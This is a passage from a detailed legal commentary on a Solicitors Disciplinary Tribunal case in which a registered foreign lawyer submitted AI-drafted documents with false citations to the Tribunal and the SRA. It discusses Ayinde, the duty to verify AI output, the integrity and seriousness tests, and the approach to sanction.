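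The two sides later disagreed about whether Kumar had corrected the Answer. Kumar said the Tribunal had allowed him to file an amended and verified version, so no lasting harm had resulted. Hitchens said there had been no amendment apart from the admissions in the April email, which contained errors of its own. Hitchens was probably right, since the only answer to the original allegation in the Tribunal's list of documents it had considered is the one dated 12 March.

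### Whether the cases were fake

Several publications reported that Kumar had cited fake cases. Legal Futures' headline used the phrase "fake AI-generated cases". Legal Cheek's headline, *Lawyer used fake AI cases to defend himself at disciplinary tribunal*, was similar, though the article itself refers more accurately to misleading quotations and incorrect authorities. ComplexDiscovery's commentary, *A lawyer fed AI citations to his own regulator* (2026), describes authorities "that generative AI invented". City AM reported that the Answer included "non-existent cases". The Law Gazette wrote of "false citations", which is the most accurate of these descriptions.

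All four cases are real. In its findings on the Answer, the Tribunal wrote that an authority called *SRA v Chan* exists but dates from 2015, that "there is such a case" as *James*, and that *Day* "does exist". It did not question the existence of *Baxendale-Walker*. Kumar's software got the references, the quotations and the legal points wrong.

The journalists did have some support from the Tribunal, however. The Tribunal said in the judgment's executive summary (paragraph 8.2) that the SRA had proved its allegation about the April email in respect of "the citing of non-existent cases and incorrect legal propositions". The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal's web page for the case reproduces that summary, including a description of the SRA's allegation that uses the word "fabricated". Even so, City AM wrongly linked the non-existent cases to the Answer, when the summary connects them with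 the email.

Paragraph 28.13, in the judgment's section on sanction, appears to contradict the summary. The Tribunal said there that harm and culpability might differ between citing "cases or propositions that did not exist" and "providing incorrect citations, as occurred here". The words "as occurred here" most naturally refer to the incorrect citations. If that reading is right, the Tribunal was saying that Kumar had not cited non-existent cases, and was putting his conduct in what is presumably the less serious group.

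That reading also has a difficulty. The Tribunal's contrast puts non-existent propositions alongside non-existent cases, and it had already found that Kumar cited *Day* and *Baxendale-Walker* for propositions they did not support, so his conduct falls partly on each side of that contrast. "As occurred here" could instead refer to the whole comparison, meaning that both kinds of error were present, but then the Tribunal would still have to say which case did not exist.

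The words "non-existent cases" in the summary have at least three possible explanations. One is that the Tribunal counted a real case name with a wrong reference as a non-existent case, since there is no *SRA v James* at [2018] EWCA Civ 2057. Researchers sometimes count this way, as Liu and colleagues did when they tested ChatGPT's default models. But in the next sentence of its summary, the Tribunal said that typographical errors in citations were not serious enough to be misconduct. For this explanation to hold, it must have treated the wrong reference for *James* as worse than a typographical error, and it never said that it did.

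It is also possible, though unlikely, that Kumar's documents cited an invented case that the judgment does not discuss. The Tribunal wrote that he had cited "a number of authorities" and then described four. But the SRA set out its complaints case by case, and an invented case would have been its best example.

The Tribunal most likely took the phrase from the SRA's allegation, where "did not exist" is the first fault listed, without adjusting it to fit the findings. On the evidence in the judgment, "fake cases" is wrong, and the summary does not justify continuing to use it.

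### The two numbers for *James*

The Tribunal also miscited *James*. At paragraph 19.8, where it recorded the SRA's criticism of Kumar's reference, it gave the correct one as [2018] EWHC 3058. At paragraph 28.18, where it relied on *James* in its reasoning about sanction, it gave [2018] EWHC 2058 (Admin).

The first number, [2018] EWHC 3058 (Admin), is right. It appears at the top of the High Court's judgment in *James*, dated 13 November 2018. Emmerson (2018), one of the SRA's barristers in the case, used it in a note published two days later.

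The wrong number differs by a single digit from both the right one and Kumar's 2057. Someone could conceivably have mixed up the right number and Kumar's while writing about them, though an ordinary typing mistake is at least as likely. The slip is in a judgment about false citations, which shows how easily a citation error gets past a careful reader. It also suggests that one wrong number is poor evidence that a writer used AI or did not read the case.

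The slip is not evidence that the Tribunal drafted its judgment with AI. Nor does it undermine the Tribunal's use of *James*, which does deal with the exceptional circumstances that can save a lawyer from being struck off. The Tribunal had the name, year and court right, and had given the correct number earlier in the same document. Kumar named the wrong court twice, gave a second wrong number after the SRA had challenged the first, and quoted words that the SRA could not find in the judgment.

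## The duty to check AI output and whether it bound Kumar

Kumar sent the April email a day after the SRA referred him to *Ayinde*. At the hearing in July, he told the Tribunal he had not believed *Ayinde* applied to him.

### The two cases in *Ayinde*

In *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), Dame Victoria Sharp and Mr Justice Johnson dealt with two unrelated cases that other High Court judges had referred to them. They sat under the *Hamid* jurisdiction, named after a 2012 case. This is the court's inherent power to regulate its own procedure and to enforce the duties that lawyers owe it.

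Frederick Ayinde wanted Haringey council to house him while it reviewed its decision that he was not in priority need. Haringey Law Centre, a charity, represented him, and Sarah Forey, a pupil (trainee) barrister, wrote the grounds of his claim. She cited five cases that do not exist. The neutral citation she gave for one of them, *El Gendi*, belongs to a case about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the council had to house him during the review, but under the statute it only "may" do so.

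The council's solicitor said on 4 February 2025 that he could not find the cases, and two weeks later that they did not exist. The law centre sent a reply that Forey had drafted, which referred to "cosmetic errors" and declined to explain them. Forey told Mr Justice Ritchie that she kept copies of cases in a box and had "dragged and dropped" *El Gendi* from her own list of cases. He rejected this because she could not have copied a case that did not exist. He ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each.

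Forey later denied using AI for legal research, though she said she might have relied on AI summaries in internet search results without realising what they were. The High Court thought that she had either deliberately included false citations or used AI and signed an untrue denial, and that either would be contempt of court. The judges still decided against contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and partly because the case raised questions about her training and supervision that such proceedings could not settle. They referred her to the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers. They also referred the solicitor in charge of the law centre to the SRA, because he had done too little after the council's letters.

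In the second case, Hamad Al-Haroun was suing Qatar National Bank and QNB Capital for £89.4 million. He did some of the legal research himself, using public AI tools among other sources. His solicitor, Abid Hussain, relied on that research in a witness statement without checking it. A judicial assistant checked 45 citations and found that 18 of the cases did not exist. One false citation attributed a decision to Mrs Justice Dias, who was dealing with the application. The High Court accepted that Hussain had not known the citations were false, since a deliberate deception of that kind was bound to fail. It referred him to the SRA, although he had already reported himself.

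*Al-Haroun* is the closer of the two to Kumar's case, because many of the citations were to real decisions. Mrs Justice Dias complained of authorities that appeared to be fictitious, did not contain the quoted passages, or did not support the points made. The SRA's list of Kumar's faults is similar, which may explain why it begins with "did not exist" even though the four cases it covers are real.

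### The duty and the court's powers

Paragraph 7 of the judgment sets out lawyers' duty to check legal research done with AI against authoritative sources before using it in their professional work, for example to advise a client or argue before a court. These sources include the government's database of legislation, the National Archives' database of judgments, the official Law Reports and the databases of reputable legal publishers. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, as Hussain did. The judges compared this responsibility to a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's work or for something found on the internet.

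In June 2025, the judges based the duty on the known risks of AI and said that free tools such as ChatGPT "are not capable of conducting reliable legal research". ChatGPT has since done well in at least one test of legal research, by Vals AI. But better software does not remove the duty, just as a lawyer still has to check the work of a trainee who is usually right.

It was not a new rule either. The judges went on to list existing rules for barristers and solicitors, including the two paragraphs of the Code that the SRA later alleged Kumar had broken. Paragraph 1.4 forbids misleading the court or others, and paragraph 2.4 requires submissions to be properly arguable.

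A court has several ways to respond to a breach, and the judges explained when most of them are suitable:

| Response | When it is suitable |
|---|---|
| Public criticism | Not enough on its own, save in exceptional circumstances |
| Wasted costs order, under which a lawyer pays costs that his own conduct caused | The lawyer acted improperly, unreasonably or negligently, this caused unnecessary costs, and an order is just |
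| Referral to the regulator | Likely to be appropriate when a lawyer puts false citations before the court |
| Contempt proceedings, with up to two years in prison | The lawyer knew that the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true; negligence is not enough |
| Referral to the police for perverting the course of justice, which carries up to life in prison | The lawyer deliberately used false material to interfere with justice; likely to be extremely rare |

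A court can also strike out a case. The judges gave no test for this, but they described *Bandla*, decided a week before the hearing in *Ayinde*. In *Bandla*, a solicitor appealing against being struck off had cited 25 non-existent cases. He never withdrew or explained them, even after the SRA pointed them out, and the judge struck out his grounds of appeal.

When deciding how to respond to false material, a court will consider how it came to be submitted, how it burdened the other side and the court, and whether the lawyer gave an immediate, full and truthful explanation. Kumar explained immediately and truthfully admitted that he had used AI, but he did so in an email that contained new false citations.

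The judges also listed warnings that the Bar Council, the Bar Standards Board, the SRA and the judiciary had already published, and concluded that guidance alone was not enough. They said heads of chambers, managing partners and regulators now had to take "practical and effective measures", and that future *Hamid* hearings would examine whether the profession's leaders had done so. They sent the judgment to the Bar Council, the Law Society and the Council of the Inns of Court, and invited them to consider urgently what further steps to take.

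The Bar Council, which represents barristers, responded with more guidance, according to Law360's *Bar Council Flags AI Pitfalls After High Court Rebuke*. The SRA published a formal warning notice, *Misuse of AI*, on 17 August 2026, 14 months after *Ayinde* and 19 days after Kumar's hearing.

### What the SRA had published when Kumar filed

The Tribunal listed three SRA publications available to Kumar in March 2026 but did not discuss their contents. Only the oldest of the three dealt with his mistake.

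The SRA's *Risk Outlook report*, published in November 2023, explained that a language model can produce "highly plausible but incorrect results", and that AI-drafted legal arguments had already included non-existent cases. The SRA warned that firms could inadvertently mislead the courts, and told them to check what their systems produced. It also advised them not to trust an AI system to judge its own accuracy, advice that applies equally to using AI to correct an AI-drafted document.

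The second item, the SRA's *Innovation* (2025), is a web page dated 27 June 2025, three weeks after *Ayinde*, with recordings of events in Leeds and Birmingham. The written part advertises practical advice on supervising and governing AI in a business and links to the 2023 report, but does not mention false citations or *Ayinde*.

The third is the SRA's *Compliance tips for solicitors regarding the use of AI and technology*, which the Tribunal dated to February 2026. It covers buying software, board oversight, client data, electronic identity checks and whether an online firm needs a physical address. It has no advice on checking case citations.

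All three were written mainly for firms. An unemployed foreign lawyer looking for the SRA's advice on AI in early 2026 could have read the newest item and found nothing about the danger he was in. This supports the High Court's complaint that guidance was not enough. It helps Kumar less, because his duty not to mislead came from the Code, and the guidance only described one way of breaking it.

### Kumar's arguments

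Kumar said that *Ayinde* did not apply to him because he was a registered foreign lawyer and not a solicitor. The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal answered that he was a regulated individual who had to comply with the standards of his profession. It could have added that *Ayinde* was never only about solicitors, since Forey was a barrister. Paragraph 9 of *Ayinde* calls for measures that reach everyone providing legal services in England and Wales, "whenever and wherever they were qualified to do so". The Tribunal quoted that paragraph but left out the words about where a lawyer qualified, which best answered Kumar's argument. The full title of the SRA's Code also includes "RFLs", its abbreviation for registered foreign lawyers, and the SRA's introduction to the Principles names them too.

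Kumar's better argument was that he was out of practice and considered himself a member of the public. He had no client and was defending himself. The wording of *Ayinde* gives him some support, since paragraph 7 is about research that lawyers use "in the course of their professional work" and paragraph 9 is about people "currently providing legal services". The Tribunal also left the first phrase out of its quotation. It answered his argument only with the general point that he was a regulated individual.

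That answer is probably right, but it rests on the SRA's rules more than on *Ayinde*. Kumar was still on the register, and the SRA applies the Principles to registered lawyers at all times, whether or not they are working. The Code is narrower. According to its introduction, it covers conduct relating to a lawyer's practice, including conduct outside the workplace that "touches realistically upon" that practice. Kumar's conduct almost certainly meets that test, because he was making legal arguments to the body that would decide whether he could stay on the register. A registered lawyer who used AI in a boundary dispute with a neighbour would be a harder case, and the judgment offers little guidance on it because the Tribunal did not discuss the test.

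Kumar had also weakened his own argument. In his written answer to the Rule 14 allegations, he accepted that he had breached Principle 1, and a member of the public cannot breach the SRA's Principles. He was asking the Tribunal to suspend him rather than strike him off, which would have kept him in the profession whose duties he said did not apply to him.

He described himself as "an unqualified lawyer" who was used to supervision. The Tribunal did not accept this either, and again gave only its general answer. He was not unqualified, since nobody can join the register without a legal qualification from another country. Supervision can excuse someone, as *Ayinde* shows. The High Court found that a paralegal at the law centre was not at fault in any way, although she had sent the "cosmetic errors" email, because she had referred everything to her supervisor or to Forey and had followed her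 supervisor's instructions. Forey said she had received little supervision. The judges took her inexperience into account in deciding against contempt proceedings, but still referred her to her regulator. Kumar was in a weaker position than either of them, because he had no supervisor in his own case and knew it. The Code also makes each lawyer personally accountable for complying with it.

On 13 April, Kumar told the SRA that he lacked the expertise to verify what the AI had produced. The Tribunal did not answer this point directly, but it said in its reasons on sanction that a lawyer is always responsible for the accuracy of his output, and that Kumar had failed to satisfy himself that his tools were reliable. On that view, a lawyer who cannot check a citation should leave it out.

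The claim is also hard to believe because Kumar had been given the reference to *Ayinde* five days earlier. Paragraph 7 of that judgment lists the places to check, including the National Archives' free database. Forey's barrister had argued that her chambers lacked textbooks and paid databases, but the High Court called this "marginal mitigation" at most, because she could have used the same free website. Checking whether a judgment supports a legal point takes more skill than looking up its number, but a legal qualification is supposed to certify that skill.

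Finally, Kumar told the Tribunal that he had been out of touch with legal developments, and he blamed his time out of practice for not knowing of "recent regulatory warnings or procedural directives". This may well be true for the Answer, but it is still a poor defence because the Code requires lawyers to keep up to date with the law and regulation governing their work. The Tribunal did not cite that requirement, but it treated his explanations as a sign that he lacked insight.

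The defence fails for the April email because by then he had the reference to *Ayinde*. The Tribunal's judgment does not record whether he read *Ayinde* before replying. If he did, and decided it applied only to solicitors, he had still read a clear account of how AI invents quotations from real cases, and then sent the SRA more invented quotations. If he did not, he ignored the one document the SRA had told him to look at.

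The Tribunal was less convincing about one part of this defence. Kumar said that he had "mistakenly believed" AI to be a "lawful drafting aid", and the Tribunal took his insistence on this as further evidence that he lacked insight. But AI is a lawful drafting aid. The High Court called it a useful tool in litigation, and according to the Bar Council's guidance, as quoted by Law360, there is "nothing inherently improper" in using reliable AI tools. Kumar's mistake was to file the draft without checking it. The Tribunal presumably meant that he was still talking about whether he could use AI when the complaint was about what he did with the output, but it did not say so in its reasons, and a reader could conclude that drafting with AI was itself the offence.

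### Regulators, tribunals and errors without AI

Two of the Tribunal's rulings apply beyond Kumar's case. The Tribunal said that, although it was a statutory tribunal and not a court, there was no difference in principle between a lawyer sending false material to a court, to a disciplinary tribunal or to a regulator. This mattered because Kumar had filed the Answer with the Tribunal but sent the April email only to the SRA.

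The Tribunal gave little reasoning for this, but the SRA's rules supply most of what is missing. The SRA's *Standards and Regulations Glossary* defines "court" to include "any court, tribunal or inquiry of England and Wales", as LexisNexis' *Your client & the court* confirms. By that definition, the Answer went to a court. The April email did not, but paragraphs 1.4 and 2.4 of the Code apply to statements made to "the court or others", which plainly includes the SRA. The Code separately requires lawyers to give the SRA full and accurate explanations when it asks for them. The SRA did not allege a breach of that rule, though the April email looks like a fairly clear one.

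The ruling therefore changes little about which statements the rules cover, but it gives lawyers reason to take their letters to a regulator more seriously. Many people would consider an email to the other side less formal than a court filing, and Kumar may have too.

The Tribunal also ruled that the duty does not depend on AI. It said the case was about a lawyer's duty in litigation, and that the same issue could arise if the errors came from an ordinary search engine or from another person for whose work the lawyer was responsible. Kumar had admitted using AI, so the Tribunal did not need to decide this, but its view agrees with *Ayinde*, where the High Court said that referral to the regulator is likely to be appropriate whether false citations come from unchecked AI "or otherwise". The High Court also mentioned a barrister, disbarred in 2008, who went to prison for 12 months after deliberately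 causing a fake authority to be put before a court.

This makes cases easier to prove. Nobody established that Forey had used AI, and Mr Justice Ritchie said he was not in a position to decide. If the SRA had to prove the use of AI, a lawyer could defend himself by denying it and deleting his chat history. Under the Tribunal's approach, the SRA can compare the document with the judgments it cites, and the lawyer has to explain any differences.

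### People who represent themselves

Someone who has never been a regulated lawyer has no duties under the Principles or the Code, and the SRA cannot take them to the Tribunal for false citations. Kingsley Napley's *AI in the Courtroom* (2026) describes a developing body of judgments about AI that involve both lawyers and people representing themselves, so this limit matters in a growing number of cases.

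The courts do have some power over such people. The law of contempt applies to non-lawyers too, and a court can throw out a case that abuses its process. In *Kruse v Karlen*, which the High Court mentioned, a Missouri appeal court dismissed a litigant's appeal because his brief contained many false citations.

English judges have mostly been gentler. The High Court accepted that Al-Haroun had not meant to mislead anyone, and said it was concerned with the lawyers rather than the litigants. In *Olsen* (2025), two people representing themselves relied on a summary of a non-existent Court of Appeal decision. Mr Justice Kerr decided "narrowly and somewhat reluctantly" not to begin contempt proceedings, because he doubted that a judge could be sure they had known it was fake. In *Harber* (2023), a woman appealing against a tax penalty gave a tribunal nine non-existent decisions. When the tribunal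 challenged them, she asked how it could know that the tax authority's cases were genuine. She had never heard of the free websites where anyone can read judgments.

It is reasonable to expect more of a lawyer than of Harber, because judges rely on lawyers to describe the law accurately and cannot look up every case themselves. But the difference in treatment is very large. Of these cases, *Zzaman* (2025), another tax appeal, has the facts closest to Kumar's. The appellant represented himself, drafted his argument with AI and cited real cases that did not support it. The tribunal responded by advising other litigants to write clear prompts, ask the software for specific paragraph numbers and tell it not to answer if it was unsure.

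The High Court doubted the last of these suggestions. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, such an instruction helped only a little, which supports the court's doubt. The court said the critical safeguard was to check the output against an authoritative source. It requires lawyers to make this check but only advises people without a regulator to do so.

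## How the Tribunal reached a finding of professional misconduct

### The added allegations

The SRA was already prosecuting Kumar over his conviction and had received both of his documents, so it already had the evidence. It added the AI allegations to the existing case under Rule 14 of the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal's procedural rules. ComplexDiscovery points out that no court referred him. In *Ayinde*, by contrast, the judges reported lawyers to their regulators, which then had to decide whether to prosecute.

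Rule 14 lets the SRA bring "further allegations in support of the application", and these don't have to resemble the original ones. This made the second half of the case much quicker than the first. The SRA produced its Rule 12 statement nearly two years after Kumar's conviction, and its Rule 14 statement about eight weeks after the discovery of the false citations.

The SRA was now Kumar's regulator, his prosecutor and one of the two bodies it accused him of misleading. These overlapping roles would have been awkward if he had disputed the facts, because SRA staff might have had to give evidence. But in his written answer of 25 June, Kumar admitted that both documents contained inaccurate citations produced by AI, and nobody gave oral evidence at the hearing. The parties disputed only whether the admitted facts amounted to breaches of five rules.

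Because of those admissions, nobody tested the wording of the first AI allegation. The SRA alleged that the Answer contained "misleading quotations from authorities", and Kumar admitted that it contained inaccurate quotations. But the SRA's detailed complaints about the Answer concerned only wrong references and unsupported points, and the false quotations it identified were all in the April email.

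### The standard of proof

The Tribunal wrote that the SRA had to prove its allegations "beyond a balance of probabilities". English law has no such standard. The phrase mixes the criminal standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt, with the civil standard, the balance of probabilities, under which a fact is proved if it is more likely true than not.

Rule 5 of the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal's rules requires the civil standard of proof. According to the Tribunal's page on the rules, this standard applies to cases certified on or after 25 November 2019, while older cases keep the stricter one. The odd phrase may be left over from the old wording. It almost certainly made no difference, because Kumar had admitted the facts, and any confusion would have made the SRA's task harder.

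### The seriousness threshold

A lawyer can break a rule without committing professional misconduct. The Tribunal took its test for misconduct from *Dentons UK and Middle East LLP v Solicitors Regulation Authority Ltd* (2026), which the Court of Appeal decided on 27 April, after Kumar's April email and before the Rule 14 statement.

The money laundering regulations required Dentons, a large law firm, to establish where a high-risk client's wealth came from, and it failed to do so. The Tribunal found that the firm had broken the regulations but dismissed the professional charges because the breach was inadvertent. The High Court disagreed, holding that any breach of the regulations automatically breached the SRA's rule about complying with legal obligations. On appeal, the judges asked the SRA's barrister whether the Tribunal would also have to find a breach if a firm's offices lacked the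 proper firefighting equipment, and he said that it would.

The judges rejected that view. They held that there is an "inherent requirement of seriousness" in deciding whether a solicitor has breached the Principles or the mandatory parts of the Code. The Tribunal must ask whether competent and reputable solicitors would consider the conduct serious enough to call it professional misconduct. The judges sent the Dentons case back for a new panel to apply this test, without clearing the firm.

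In Kumar's case the Tribunal dealt with the test very briefly, saying that the seriousness was "self-evident" because one allegation arose from a criminal conviction and the other concerned a lawyer's duty not to mislead a court or tribunal. The first reason is convincing. The second considers only the kind of duty, although the Court of Appeal had called seriousness a question of fact and degree in each case. A misleading statement in a lawyer's document can be trivial, such as a wrong date.

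The facts supported a fuller explanation of the finding. Kumar's Answer was wrong in some respect about all four authorities the Tribunal discussed, and he was using them to influence the outcome of his own case. He then sent more false citations a day after the SRA had warned him about the first ones. Competent solicitors would very likely regard that as serious.

Kumar had also dropped the authority that could have helped him most on this point. In *Dentons*, the judges relied heavily on *Day*, the decision that he had misdescribed in the Answer and then apparently withdrawn. The High Court in *Day* had said that seriousness and culpability generally matter when a tribunal decides whether a lawyer has broken a rule. One of the solicitors in that case had, as a trainee, typed an exact copy of a handwritten translation relevant to a public inquiry and then destroyed the original. The judges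 upheld the decision to clear her. *Day* did not help Kumar with his conviction, but it gave him a respectable starting point for arguing that a careless error is not misconduct. He would still have struggled, because the Tribunal in *Day* had found that the solicitor was not even negligent, and Kumar admitted that he was.

### The five alleged breaches

The SRA relied on the same conduct for all five breaches.

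| Rule | The SRA's argument | Kumar's reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle 1: uphold the rule of law and the proper administration of justice | He gave misleading material to the SRA and put it before the Tribunal | He accepted the breach but said that he had caused no lasting harm | Proved |
| Principle 2: uphold public trust and confidence | The public would not expect a lawyer to use false citations on a tribunal or his regulator | His "technological negligence" had created a risk to the profession's reputation, but he had not breached public trust | Proved |
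| Principle 5: act with integrity | By using false citations, propositions and quotations, he fell short of his profession's ethical standards | He had shown incompetence and poor judgment while seriously ill, not a lack of integrity | Proved |
| Paragraph 1.4: do not mislead or attempt to mislead | He misled or attempted to mislead both the Tribunal and the SRA | He had made no conscious attempt to mislead | Proved |
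| Paragraph 2.4: make only properly arguable submissions | Submissions with false citations, quotations or propositions were not properly arguable | He had not knowingly made false submissions | Proved only for *Day* and *Baxendale-Walker* |

In his replies on the first two Principles, Kumar conceded most of the argument. On Principle 1, he pointed to a lack of lasting harm, which is a reason for a lighter sanction but not a defence. On Principle 2, the SRA argued that his conduct carried a "very real risk" of bringing the profession into disrepute. Kumar admitted creating such a risk, so he disputed little more than whether to call it a breach.

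Kumar's claim of incompetence was a defence to the allegation that he lacked integrity (Principle 5), but it also came close to an admission that he had breached the duty to maintain public trust (Principle 2). In *Wingate v SRA* (2018), the leading decision on integrity, Lord Justice Jackson said that a solicitor who acts with integrity can still breach that duty through carelessness, if it goes beyond ordinary negligence and amounts to "manifest incompetence".

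### Wrong numbers and unarguable submissions

The SRA first argued that all the false material in the two documents broke paragraph 2.4. Hitchens conceded, when the Tribunal questioned him, that a citation error alone would not amount to advancing an unarguable case. He relied instead on *Day* and *Baxendale-Walker*, which Kumar had cited for points they do not support. The Tribunal found a breach only for those two cases.

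The concession was right, because a wrong case number does not change the content of an argument, which is what makes it good or bad. If Kumar had described *James* accurately and got only the number wrong, the Tribunal could have found the judgment by name and considered his point.

For the other two cases, the Tribunal must have treated Kumar's claim about the authority as part of his submission, although it did not say so. Both of his legal points were at least arguable. The SRA agreed that it must act fairly, which was the point he had taken from *Baxendale-Walker*. His point from *Day* was about proportionate sanctions, and the Tribunal later said that its own sanction had to be "fair and proportionate". But Kumar could not properly argue that these two decisions established those points. It is sensible to count the claim about the authority as part of the submission, because a point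 carries more weight if an earlier court has decided it.

By that reasoning, *Chan* also belonged on the list. In the April email, Kumar cited it for a point about health that, according to the SRA, it does not support. The Tribunal did not explain why it left *Chan* out. It was probably just following Hitchens, who had named two cases, so the omission does not mean that Kumar's use of *Chan* was acceptable.

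In its executive summary, the Tribunal went further than the concession and said that typographical errors in case citations were not serious enough to be misconduct. This fits *Dentons*, because competent solicitors make such errors and do not consider each other guilty of misconduct for them. The Tribunal itself made one when it cited *James*. ComplexDiscovery calls the Tribunal's line "a workable standard rather than a slogan".

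The line works well when someone has the right number and mistypes it, but that isn't how Kumar's numbers went wrong. His first reference for *Chan* had the wrong year and a completely different number, and it came from software. The Tribunal did not say whether a number made up by AI counts as typographical. That should matter to a regulator, because an invented number suggests that the lawyer never opened the judgment, rather than that he proofread poorly.

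### Integrity without dishonesty

Kumar repeatedly denied dishonesty, although the SRA never alleged it. He denied "dishonest intent" and any "deliberate attempt to deceive", and said that he did not lack "subjective ethical integrity". The Tribunal reminded him more than once that dishonesty was not part of the case.

The Tribunal had good reason to treat dishonesty and lack of integrity separately. In an earlier appeal, summarised in Counsel's *Kiani v Solicitors Regulation Authority*, the High Court quashed the parts of a Tribunal judgment that suggested a solicitor had been dishonest, because nobody had alleged dishonesty, but left in place the findings that she lacked integrity.

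The legal difference comes from *Wingate*, in which the Court of Appeal restored the distinction after a High Court judge had cast doubt on it in 2017. According to Kingsley Napley's *The quality of integrity* (2018), the existence of a separate offence of lacking integrity was uncertain after the judge's remarks. The barrister Hill (2026), in *Solicitor standards*, reproduces the main passages of the judgment, in which Lord Justice Jackson defined integrity as keeping to the ethical standards of one's profession.

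Dishonesty depends on what a person knew or believed, judged by the standards of ordinary people. A lawyer who sincerely believes that a citation is correct is not lying about it, but he may still lack integrity, because his profession requires more than sincerity. Lord Justice Jackson said that professionals do not have to be "paragons of virtue", but that a lawyer making submissions must take "particular care not to mislead" and be more scrupulous about accuracy than people are in everyday conversation. One of his examples of a lack of integrity was a solicitor "recklessly, but not dishonestly, allowing a court to be misled".

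*Wingate* therefore suggests a rough scale of seriousness. Ordinary negligence breaches none of these Principles, manifest incompetence breaches the duty to maintain public trust, recklessness about misleading a court shows a lack of integrity, and dishonesty is more serious still.

Kumar's descriptions of his own conduct fall at several points on this scale. He called it incompetence and "technological negligence" and, according to the Tribunal's summary of his written answer, also attributed the errors to "recklessness". That was an unfortunate word, given Lord Justice Jackson's example. Kumar may not have meant it in the legal sense, which usually involves knowing about a risk and unreasonably taking it.

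It is debatable whether Kumar was reckless in that sense when he used AI for the Answer. The Tribunal later found that he had started using AI "without giving any proper thought to the consequences", which sounds more like carelessness. Recklessness is much clearer in the April email, because by then he knew from the SRA, which had just told him, that his AI-drafted Answer contained errors, and he used AI again without checking the result. The Tribunal did not separate the two documents when it found a lack of integrity, but the evidence supports that finding far better for the email.

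Judges and lawyers disagree about how broadly to read *Wingate*. In *Hurst*, a High Court decision from January 2026, Mrs Justice Collins Rice said that a lack of integrity implies a degree of "moral turpitude". She described such findings as findings of bad faith, which need a higher standard of proof and fuller reasoning. If she is right, the finding against Kumar is hard to defend, since the SRA did not allege bad faith and the Tribunal gave few reasons.

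Mrs Justice Lang refused to follow *Hurst* in a case about the solicitor Scott Halborg. She held that the earlier authorities did not support it, and applied *Wingate* instead. In Kumar's case, the Tribunal mentioned neither decision. Kumar might try to use *Hurst* in his appeal, but *Wingate* is a Court of Appeal decision and binds the High Court.

The law firm RPC has criticised *Wingate* on different grounds. It argues that a separate duty of integrity is redundant if "ethical standards" means all the conduct rules, and that if it means only some of them, nobody has said which. It also finds the example about accuracy problematic. Kingsley Napley, which acted for Dentons, has written that *Wingate* widened what may count as a lack of integrity. Capsticks, which acted for the SRA against Dentons, took a more relaxed view. In *Court of Appeal confirms integrity is a more nebulous concept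 than honesty*, it accepted that regulators would see the judgment as a green light but said they must still scrutinise the facts of each case.

Kumar's case gives some support to RPC's objection. The SRA argued that he breached Principle 5 because he used false citations and so fell short of professional standards. It made the same complaint under Principles 1 and 2, and again under the Code. Without a further element, such as recklessness, every serious breach of the Code would also breach Principle 5.

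### Whether the admissions were enough

The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal found the breaches of Principles 1, 2 and 5 and paragraph 1.4 proved "on the basis of the Respondent's admissions". Five paragraphs earlier, however, it had recorded that Kumar admitted breaching only Principle 1. The two statements are consistent only if "admissions" refers to the facts he had admitted.

A tribunal can find a lack of integrity on admitted facts. Halborg had pursued a long series of hopeless applications in a family trust dispute. He admitted the facts and several breaches, including of Principles 1 and 2 and paragraph 2.4, but denied that he lacked integrity. According to Solicitors Journal's *Halborg v Solicitors Regulation Authority*, integrity was the only issue before the Tribunal, which found against him, and the High Court upheld the decision. Legal Futures' *Solicitor fails in challenge to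 suspension over litigation misconduct* reports that Mrs Justice Lang also rejected his complaint that the Tribunal had looked beyond the agreed statement of facts.

The Tribunal must still decide what admitted facts amount to, and its reasoning on this was thin. It said expressly that it had applied the *Wingate* test to Kumar's conviction. For the AI allegations, it cited *Wingate* at the start of its findings but then moved from the admissions to its conclusion without explaining why his conduct showed a lack of integrity. Its best reasons appear in the later section on sanction, where it said he had failed to check his work and had repeated the misconduct after a warning.

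An appeal judge would probably treat those reasons as part of the finding. In a passage that Hill quotes, Mr Justice Morris said that specialist tribunals need not draft their decisions elaborately and that judges should read them as a whole. Under *Wingate*, judges should also respect the Tribunal's view of what integrity requires unless it has made an error of law.

A breach of paragraph 1.4 is harder to establish. An attempt to mislead normally involves intent, which the SRA did not allege. Misleading people normally means getting them to believe something false, and the Tribunal identified nobody who believed Kumar's citations. The SRA's barrister found the errors in the Answer more than three months before the hearing, and the SRA challenged the April email within four days. On an ordinary reading, Kumar arguably did neither. The SRA said he had "misled or attempted to mislead", and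 the Tribunal did not specify which he had done.

Judges often use "misleading" more loosely, to cover material that would mislead a reader who trusted it. In another case, reported by the Law Gazette, a solicitor had filed unchecked case summaries and admitted only an oversight. The judge still said that "misleading material was placed before the court" and called this inexcusable. The SRA's guidance on Principle 1 also supports a broader reading. It says that a solicitor is likely to be in breach if he misleads the court, "or knowingly or recklessly" allows others to do so. This wording suggests that a solicitor may himself mislead the court without knowledge or recklessness.

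This looser reading is probably the better one. Otherwise, whether a careless document broke the rule would depend on whether the other side checked it. But the looser reading makes paragraph 1.4 very wide, since almost any mistake about the law could mislead someone. Only the seriousness test in *Dentons* would separate misconduct from an ordinary error, so a tribunal that relies on carelessness needs to explain why the error was serious. Kumar's April email would pass that test easily because he had been warned the day before. The Answer is a closer case, and the Tribunal's statement that the seriousness was self-evident does not settle it.

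## Why the sanction was striking off

After a finding of misconduct, the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal can impose anything from no sanction to removal from the register. Under its procedural rules, it must consider its own guidance when choosing. In Kumar's case it used the eleventh edition of its *Guidance Note on Sanction* (2025), which covers registered foreign lawyers as well as solicitors.

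### How the Tribunal chooses a sanction

The guidance takes its method from *Fuglers*, a 2014 High Court decision. The panel assesses how serious the misconduct was, considers the purpose of sanctions, and chooses the sanction that best serves that purpose.

Seriousness depends first on culpability (how much the lawyer is to blame) and harm. Culpability covers motive, planning, experience and control over events. Harm includes damage to the profession's reputation, and damage the lawyer should have foreseen even if it never happened. The panel then adjusts for aggravating factors, such as repetition or a criminal offence, and mitigating ones, such as insight or early and frank admissions. It should not count the same factor twice. The panel considers illness, family and money, as "personal mitigation", only once it has a provisional sanction in mind.

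To reach that provisional sanction, the panel starts with the mildest option and works upward until it finds one that is adequate:

| Sanction | When it is suitable |
|---|---|
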